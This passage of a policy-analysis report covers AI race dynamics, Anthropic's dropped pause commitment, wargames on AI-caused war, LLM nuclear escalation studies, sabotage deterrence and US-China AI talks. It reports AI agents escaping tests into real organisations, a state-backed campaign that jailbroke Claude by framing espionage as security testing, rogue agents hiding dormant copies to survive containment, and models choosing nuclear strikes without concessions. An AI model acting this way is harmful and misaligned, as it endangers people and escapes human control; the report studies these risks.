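The model's high risk estimates depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the winner gets a decisive prize. At an enmity of 1, the loser gets nothing even if the winner's AI works perfectly. If the loser instead got three quarters of the value of winning, enmity would be 0.25, and the risk in a two-team race where each team knows both teams' capabilities would fall from 67% to 23%. The lower enmity may better describe AI companies, since the second company to release a good model can still sell it.

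The other assumption is that a disaster ruins everyone. If it instead ruined only the winner, and the loser then took the whole prize, losing would be less frightening because the rival might fail. In the worked example, the teams would stop cutting safety at a level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 25%.

Teams have more incentive to cut safety if outsiders suffer most of the harm. Suppose the winner keeps half of its prize even after a disaster, while the loser gets nothing either way. Extra risk then reduces the winner's expected prize by only half as much as it would if a disaster destroyed the whole prize, so each team always gains by cutting safety further. Both teams drop to zero safety, and disaster is certain. The incidents of 2026 were far milder, but some of the harm fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

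Making developers pay for the damage they cause would therefore help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent against the largest disasters.

### Can a careful runner-up overtake the winner?

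Some researchers doubt that coming first is so valuable. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that the United States overtook Britain economically because it spread new production methods widely, even though other countries led in some of the new industries. In 2025, he described competition over AI as a sprint to build a sufficiently advanced system, followed by a marathon in which countries spread it through their economies and collect the benefits.

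In the RAND analysis *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds the cost of accidents to Ding's marathon. He expects frequent AI incidents, partly because organisations are putting autonomous agents into systems already prone to Perrow's normal accidents. The long-run outcome then depends on how much of AI's benefit remains after a country has paid for the damage. Jackson sets out four scenarios between abundance and extinction, ranging from a large net benefit to a large net cost. In the middle two, costs are nearly as large as benefits or slightly larger, and he shows that a runner-up could win the marathon in these scenarios with costs only 5% lower than the leader's.

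The table illustrates his idea with invented numbers. In this example, AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the runner-up starts three years after the winner.

| Scenario | Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly balance | Runner-up's yearly balance | When the runner-up's total moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 20 | +80 | +81 | After 243 years |
| Small net benefit | 95 | +5 | +9.75 | After about 6 years |
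| Small net cost | 102 | −2 | +3.1 | At once |
| Large net cost | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | At once, though both lose |

In the second row, repeated incidents cancel a three-year lead fairly quickly because they use up nearly all of the winner's benefits. In the first row, the same 5% advantage is practically worthless, because even a runner-up that started only six months late would need about 40 years to catch up. Jackson describes the costs of AI incidents so far as relatively modest and mostly confined to the people or organisations that caused them, so his case for resilience is mainly about insuring against a much worse future.

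The runner-up could also learn from the winner's mistakes, and a country that never joined the sprint would not have to recover its cost. American investment in advanced AI is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But the table assumes that each country suffers only from its own incidents. Jackson expects damage to cross borders in the worse scenarios, so a country could be harmed by its neighbours' accidents before it received any benefits.

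Resilience also differs from careful development in who benefits. A country that keeps its hospitals able to work without AI gets most of the benefit itself. A developer that spends an extra two months testing a model protects everyone, including its rivals, but it alone bears the delay. Jackson gives governments a good selfish reason to invest in resilience, but a weaker one to make their developers slow down.

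His argument also holds only if the competition is long. If the first country with very advanced AI could sabotage its rivals' programmes, or improve its own systems too quickly for anyone to catch up, a runner-up's lower costs would not help. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible, but governments may race if they merely believe it is.

The official plans that Jackson reviews show some of this thinking. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government expects national advantage to come from rapid development and deployment. China's latest five-year plan includes a system for managing AI's risks throughout its life cycle, and its "AI+" policy calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Jackson finds that neither country treats the ability to manage AI risks and emergencies as a source of advantage over rivals. The plans show how the two governments think about competition,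 but not that either has abandoned a particular safeguard because of the other.

### What competition did to Anthropic's promise

The evidence on companies is more direct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version set out the safeguards the company would need at each level of capability. If a model's abilities outran those safeguards, Anthropic had to pause or delay. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

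According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

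This is close to the reasoning in the race model, except that the model's teams care only about their own results, whereas Anthropic argues that the whole world would be less safe if careful developers fell behind and could no longer do useful safety research. That may be true, but any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, even if that belief is wrong.

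The change is good evidence that competition weakened a promise, but weaker evidence that it made Anthropic's models more dangerous, because a company can drop a promise to pause and still keep its other precautions. No one can tell whether Anthropic would have kept the promise without rivals. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings from using it for more than two years. It had always been free to revise the policy.

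Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

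The race model is consistent with this, since it predicts that competition leads to too little care, but usually not to none. The sacrifice may also have been smaller than it looked. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't verify the delay. But the post argues that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

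Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also make companies more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, so he does not think the trade-off is worthwhile.

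### Companies or countries?

Commercial and national rivalry can produce the same behaviour. In the race model's table, two bitterly hostile states (enmity 1) and five moderately hostile companies (enmity 0.5) end up with almost the same risk, 67%, when everyone knows everyone's capability. We therefore can't tell from a skipped test alone which rivalry was responsible. It helps more to ask what would have removed the pressure. A US law would help if a company fears an American rival that the law also binds, but it might make the fear worse if the rival is Chinese.

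Most of the evidence from the companies concerns commercial rivalry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". The September essay proposes three steps: developers give independent evaluators lasting access to their work, companies in democracies agree on standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Some forms of the second are legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

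Employees had made a similar appeal on 28 July, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow things down alone.

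Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would do better if they both held back. The statement shows that many insiders feel this pressure. But they gave up little by signing it, and a company already ahead may benefit from rules that are expensive for newcomers. One start-up founder, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), made this complaint about Amodei's proposals.

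The same partisan site reports Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right about both gaps, American companies could all take an extra three months and probably stay ahead of China, but a company that did so alone might fall behind its American rivals. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses each new frontier model to help build the next. Repeated waits could eventually erase the US lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

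Rivalry between states gives governments a reason not to impose such limits. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". If fear of China keeps the United States from regulating its companies, the commercial race between them continues. Great-power rivalry could therefore make developers less careful even if they never thought about China.

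Amodei's plan might increase hostility between the US and China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to preserve the lead of the US and its allies, partly through restrictions on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

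Both sides' concerns fit into the race model. If everyone knows that the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If chip restrictions increase the lead to 0.3 but raise enmity to 0.9, the safety level falls to 0.33. Restrictions that produced the same lead but kept enmity below 0.75 would make the leader more careful than before. Nobody can measure enmity precisely enough to say which case applies to the United States and China.

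Rivalry can also make a government more cautious about releasing AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models. But export controls mainly limit who can use a finished model, and do much less to make companies careful during training and internal testing, when most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened.

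## Could an AI incident start or escalate a war?

Most of the known break-ins of 2026 began as accidents in testing. Before responding to such an intrusion, a government would want to know whose AI agents were responsible and whether anyone had sent them. If it guessed wrong, it might go to war over something no other government had done.

### Twenty-six deaths and no culprit

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran at RAND in *Infinite Potential*. Over two months in 2025, four groups of 11 to 14 people each spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows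 who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. By then the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

In the first half, the players had to recommend a response without knowing the cause, and their recommendations depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from acting elsewhere, above all in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If a rogue AI system had done it, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

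The players saw these responses as incompatible. The United States could hardly send forces towards Taiwan to confront China while asking Chinese officials for close cooperation on an emergency inside both countries' networks. Mistaking a runaway AI system for a Chinese attack would alienate the country whose help mattered most, while mistaking a Chinese attack for an accident could give China information about American defences.

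Waiting for better evidence also seemed dangerous to the players, who worried that more attacks might follow and so favoured more aggressive responses. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, and a government could take them while it investigated. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

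The exercise cannot show how likely a real government would be to choose war. Smith and colleagues had no control group, such as players who faced the same attack but knew the culprit from the start, so they could not measure how much the uncertainty changed people's decisions. They also didn't report how many players favoured military action. The organisers explicitly asked players how to respond to uncertain attribution, so the players' emphasis on attribution is unsurprising. Players knew that the exercise was about advanced AI, which probably made them quicker to suspect a rogue system than real officials would be. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs.

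However, the conflict between the responses does not depend on such statistics, and anyone can check the reasoning without running the exercise again. The exercise may also have made the investigation too quick. Its investigators found the answer in a week, whereas OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, even though it had their records.

### Why officials would suspect a state

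In July 2025, about fifty experts met in Washington to discuss AI and cybersecurity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), they broadly agreed that AI had so far given attackers only incremental help. They also warned that agents able to work alone even briefly might make attacks harder to control and attribute.

Two months later, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. The company said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing and directed it at about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. A small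 number of the intrusions succeeded.

This kind of operation could look to a victim much like the work of agents that nobody controlled. After GTG-1002, an American official who found AI agents inside a power company would have good reason to suspect China. Anthropic could trace the campaign because the hackers used its service. If they had run a downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company would have had records of what they asked it to do. The model's country of origin would not identify them either, since anyone can download a Chinese or an American model.

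Officials could weigh weak evidence correctly and still wrongly blame a state for an intrusion by a runaway AI. Suppose they believe that states are behind nine in ten serious intrusions by AI agents. They then discover that the agents are taking over factory robots, which they think a runaway system is five times as likely to do as a state-controlled one. The odds that a state is responsible fall from 9:1 to 9:5, but a state is still the more likely culprit, at 64%.

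Investigators must also work out whether a government was responsible. If agents escaped from a Chinese company's test, an investigator might correctly trace them to China but wrongly conclude that the Chinese government had sent them. For this reason, the players in RAND's exercise asked for ways to distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks. The American government could be wrongly blamed in the same way. In June, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal of Australia, an American ally. China might have been much less ready to believe that a similar intrusion was an accident.

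### Would governments hold back?

History gives some reason to expect restraint. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011, and that most of the operations were limited. Later cases fit this pattern. In 2022, Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack that had disrupted government services. It considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause, but cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

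Cyber operations can take the place of violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. Leaders feel less pressure to retaliate against cyberattacks because most do damage that people can repair, and because leaders can often keep the attacks quiet or pretend not to know who was responsible.

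Those reasons would be much weaker after 26 deaths. A government could not keep a disaster in Los Angeles quiet, and repairing the computers would not satisfy the victims' families. No publicly confirmed cyberattack on infrastructure has killed that many people, so past restraint does not show how leaders would react to one that did. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for other attacks, even when they judged the damage comparable. This suggests that some restraint might survive a deadly attack, although survey respondents do not face the pressure on a president who fears another attack within hours.

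States are less likely to respond to a cyberattack with restraint when they are already in conflict. In May 2019, during two days of heavy fighting with Hamas in Gaza, Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using. Israel was already carrying out air strikes, so bombing one more target was a much smaller step than starting a war over a cyberattack. Leaders may also interpret the same intrusion differently in a crisis. A power failure near a naval base that might look like ordinary crime in a quiet year might look like preparation for an invasion when rival fleets are facing each other.

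The record is therefore good reason to expect that governments will seldom go to war over stolen data or a short disruption in peacetime, but it offers little evidence of how they would respond to an attack that kills many people during a confrontation between great powers.

### Warning, targeting and command

AI could also make a crisis it didn't cause more dangerous, because armed forces may use it to detect attacks, find targets and advise commanders. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who studied military AI as a source of global catastrophe, consider swarms of autonomous weapons unlikely to cause one soon, because existing weapons of mass destruction are cheaper and easier to produce in dangerous quantities. They are more worried about AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons systems. They set the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths, far below the tenth of humanity used elsewhere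 in this reference.

A missile fired from one continent to another takes about half an hour to arrive. Officers have to detect it, judge whether the warning is real and reach a leader, who may then have only minutes to decide how to respond. AI that analyses satellite and radar data faster could give the leader more time. It could also leave less time if commanders come to expect a decision as soon as the system produces its analysis, or if they believe they must act sooner because a rival's forces have become faster.

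Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a system examines a million harmless signals a year and mistakes one for an attack. If a real surprise attack comes once in a thousand years, any given alarm is about a thousand times as likely to be false as true. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few. An officer who had learned to trust an AI system that was nearly always right might find that judgement harder to make.

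AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. Submarines and mobile launchers provide much of that assurance because they are hard to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that future AI might locate both, or enable missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. A government that feared its rival had either capability, even without proof, might launch earlier in a crisis or let more officers launch without its approval.

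Rogue agents could add to this fear by accident. Some American satellites and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If an agent broke into one of these systems to get computing power, the US military might think an enemy was trying to blind it before a nuclear strike.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). Their study for CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, adds that language models can still influence those decisions through the assessments and options that reach a leader. If software has summarised the intelligence and drafted three responses, a president still formally makes the decision but may never see any other options.

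It is uncertain how soon any of this will matter. Maas and his co-authors expect many early military uses to be fairly mundane, such as logistics and maintenance. Technical problems, incompatible procurement rules and embarrassing accidents could also slow adoption.

### What language models choose in simulated crises

In an early test of what advice such software might give, Rivera and co-authors put five language models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2, in charge of invented countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reports that the models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now old, so the results matter mainly as a starting point for later work.

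In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

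At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack (one on the enemy's homeland) in 76%. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
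| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. In games with an announced final turn, it used them every time and won three quarters of the games. A test without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different storylines, so he could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

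When one model made a nuclear threat or launched a nuclear strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minor gesture to surrender, and none ever used one.

Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an officer acting without orders. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, and accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a very aggressive step short of a full attack, and the program turned it into a full attack. Gemini started the third deliberately. The two accidental wars show how an accident can be much more dangerous when both sides have already escalated.

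Jensen and colleagues gave eight models single multiple-choice decisions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Both of those models are Chinese. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, but only 1.9% of the time, and it was also the model that most often chose not to escalate at all.

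Payne's 95% differs so much from these figures partly because it is a share of games rather than decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences between the models and scenarios, and from players in long games having to respond to an opponent's earlier attacks.

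Small changes to a prompt can also alter a model's answer. When Jensen and colleagues repeated an escalation question five times, with the options in random order, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An official who asked a model only once could easily mistake a partly random answer for considered advice.

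### Why the games do not predict governments

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through war games, object to treating these simulations as a substitute for games with people. They explain in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that human games reveal how experienced people argue, misunderstand evidence and behave under stress. Simulations in which models play each other instead show how the models behave.

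They also suggest that the models may escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is largely about threats and resolve and much less about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that rivals will believe their threats, but voice their doubts in private. A model would learn mostly from the public statements.

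Payne's scenarios may have encouraged aggression too. One included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeatedly cited this as a reason to press its advantage. The model risked only losing a game, while a real leader might fear for their own family, listen to a reluctant general or wait.

In the one study with a human comparison, Lamparth and co-authors (2024) tested models and national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models did.

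The simulations are more useful as a warning about relying on AI models for advice in a crisis. If a model never proposes a concession, its list of options may leave out the one that would end the crisis. A government could reduce this danger by asking several models, repeating each question and requiring people to write at least one peaceful option. These steps would show where the models' answers differ, though they wouldn't make the models reliable.

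### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They argue that states can discourage reckless AI development by threatening to sabotage it. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

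If a state is close to building superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to disable the project before it is finished, because the state may be able to use the system to dominate them, or may lose control of it and endanger everyone. A state that expects this sabotage gains little from racing ahead, so it may slow down or agree to inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists to a large extent and could delay superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

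They describe an escalating series of attacks that starts with spying, followed by covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and physical strikes. The last step is a wider conflict that threatens targets unconnected with AI. They doubt that physical strikes would be necessary, because large data centres are vulnerable and difficult to hide. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

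The strongest argument for the proposal is that it gives governments a selfish reason to be careful even if they don't trust one another. A state can fear losing an expensive data centre without sharing its rival's concerns about AI safety. But this form of deterrence lacks some features of nuclear deterrence.

Rivals can count missiles more easily than they can judge AI progress. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are running a chatbot or training a dangerous system. Better methods might also let a developer reach the same result with fewer chips. Timing makes the problem worse, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would check a site without revealing its secrets, but they acknowledge that such inspectors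 are still speculative.

It is also unclear how much progress would justify an attack, because AI usually improves in small steps, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Suppose a government expects to suffer 100 units of harm if a rival's project succeeds. Sabotage would certainly stop the project, but it would do the government 5 units of harm and have a 30% chance of causing a war that does another 60. The expected harm from sabotage is 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 23 units, so the government should attack once it thinks the project has more than a 23% chance of success. The rival might believe it was safe until that chance reached 50%, continue the project and be surprised by the attack.

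Making sabotage less likely to cause a war would not necessarily solve this, because the government might attack more often. If the chance of war fell to 10%, the expected cost of an attack would fall to 11, and the government would have reason to attack even with an 11% chance of success.

The proposal also requires states to be both open and secretive. Deterrence works only if rivals know that a state is willing to attack and don't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend preparing attacks that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary software faults. Training runs fail unpredictably even without interference, so a developer might mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, and its government might retaliate for an attack that never happened. Sabotage could also disable the monitoring that keeps a dangerous system contained.

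Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme fit the expectation that covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to cause a war. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges without causing a war, and Iran later repaired much of the damage. In June 2025, Israel began bombing nuclear and military targets in Iran, the United States joined it, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base. But Iran was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. A great power whose most valuable data centre had been destroyed could retaliate far more severely.

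The threat of sabotage may therefore discourage some reckless projects, but it would be a dangerous substitute for inspections and agreed limits. The threat would work best if states agreed in advance on what they would tolerate, but reaching that agreement would require some of the trust that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

### From an incident to a great-power war

An AI accident could cause a war between great powers through mistaken attribution only if several things went wrong in turn. The table lists the evidence for each step and some ways to prevent it.

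| Step | Evidence so far | How to break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents do serious damage | Agents broke into real organisations in 2026, but nobody reported deaths | Isolate tests, limit agents' access and act on early alerts |
| The victim's government blames a rival | Attribution has been slow, and states do use AI agents; no publicly known case of a government blaming a rival for an AI accident | Keep records of what agents do, and have developers admit quickly that an agent is theirs |
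| It responds with force | Past cyberattacks have rarely led to this, but none was as deadly as the one in RAND's exercise | Start with defensive measures that suit any culprit |
| The rival retaliates and the fighting spreads | Many past wars spread this way, but nuclear powers have seldom fought each other directly | Keep responses limited, and leave the other side a way to stop |
| Someone uses nuclear weapons | No use in war since 1945, but several false alarms | Give leaders time, keep people in charge and protect the forces that would survive an attack |

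A chain with this many steps is unlikely to be completed after any one incident. Suppose that after a serious incident there is a 20% chance that the victim blames a rival, a 5% chance that it then uses force, and a 20% chance that the rival retaliates and a major war follows. The chance of a major war is then 0.2%. If 5% of such wars become nuclear, the chance of nuclear war is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people shouldn't treat every AI incident as a near miss with nuclear war.

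A confrontation between great powers could make every step more likely. Leaders would be quicker to suspect their rival, more willing to use force and less willing to back down. If each of the four probabilities doubled, the chance of a war would rise eightfold to 1.6%, and the chance of nuclear war sixteenfold to 0.16%. With several serious incidents a year, the risk would be substantial. Billions of people could starve after a nuclear war.

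Some routes to war have fewer steps. A false warning of a missile attack could trigger retaliation before any damage had occurred. If someone sabotaged an AI project, the victim might correctly identify the attacker. Faster attribution would not prevent a war in that case, and might even make retaliation easier.

When an incident is accidental, it is probably easiest to stop escalation early, before the victim's government has publicly accused anyone. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile that landed in Pakistan. Nobody died. India took two days to admit the mistake, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. An AI developer might be slower to admit that a deadly agent belonged to it, because it could face lawsuits or criminal charges. Pakistan could also examine the wreckage of a single missile and see that no others followed. A government under attack by thousands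 of software agents would find it harder to believe that nobody had sent them.

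## Could rival states cooperate to stop an AI incident and repair the damage?

Even if a government correctly concluded that nobody had sent the agents, it would still have to stop them. It could not do this alone if the agents were running on computers in several countries, and its main rival might control some of the machines, records and spare parts it needed.

### What a rival could refuse

Investigators need records from wherever the agents ran. After the July attack, only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, and it chose to show some of it to outsiders. If the developer had been Chinese, its government might have stopped it from sharing such records with Americans. The records can reveal how capable an unreleased model is, which software flaws it has found and who ignored a warning. Admitting fault might also bring sanctions, while a government that stayed silent could hope that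 nobody ever proved where the agents came from. The US government would have the same reasons to withhold an American company's records from China.

A government cannot switch off computers in another country without hacking or bombing them. It may not even know whom to ask, because an agent's developer, the owner of its computers and the government with legal power over them could be in three different countries. Chinese companies, for example, have rented computing power in third countries, a practice the United States recently moved to prevent, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. A government that received a list of data centres to shut down might suspect a trick to halt its best AI project. If it refused, its own companies could keep working while everyone else's stood idle.

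If one country refused to cooperate, it could undo much of the others' work. Suppose agents are running on 10 million computers, and every country except one clears its machines, leaving agents on 1 million. If that number doubled every 1.2 hours, as it did with the WannaCry worm, it would return to 10 million in about four hours, unless the other countries had fixed the flaw the agents used to spread before reconnecting their machines. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might also leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when the restrictions end, so countries would have to agree on when to reconnect as well as when to disconnect.

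Some countermeasures could alarm a rival even if a government used them only at home. If the United States suddenly cut most of its internet connections, China might think an American attack was coming. Warning China first would help, but it would also reveal when American networks were weakest, and the AI system might intercept the message. A government that said nothing would keep the advantage of surprise and avoid objections from other countries.

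Replacement equipment raises different fears. A country that gives away its spare transformers may need them itself a week later, and refusing keeps a rival weak for longer. The recipient may also distrust the equipment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in 2019 US officials took a Chinese-made transformer from the port of Houston to a national laboratory for inspection. The officials have not published their findings. Countries can also use raw materials as leverage, including the gallium, germanium and antimony that electronics manufacturers use. China's suspension of its ban on exporting these three materials to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

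### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks. In September 2026, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day.

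The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China called it AI. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026".

The presidents' remarks differed more. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

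On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China AI dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported him as saying they were still establishing the channel.

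Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, reported by The Straits Times, included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent later told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement.

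It is unclear whether the formal exchange took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no public report seems to show that they met. The presidents did discuss AI in November, so the governments could say they had loosely kept their promise. But that conversation cannot replace a meeting where officials work out who would call whom in an incident.

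### What is missing from the channel

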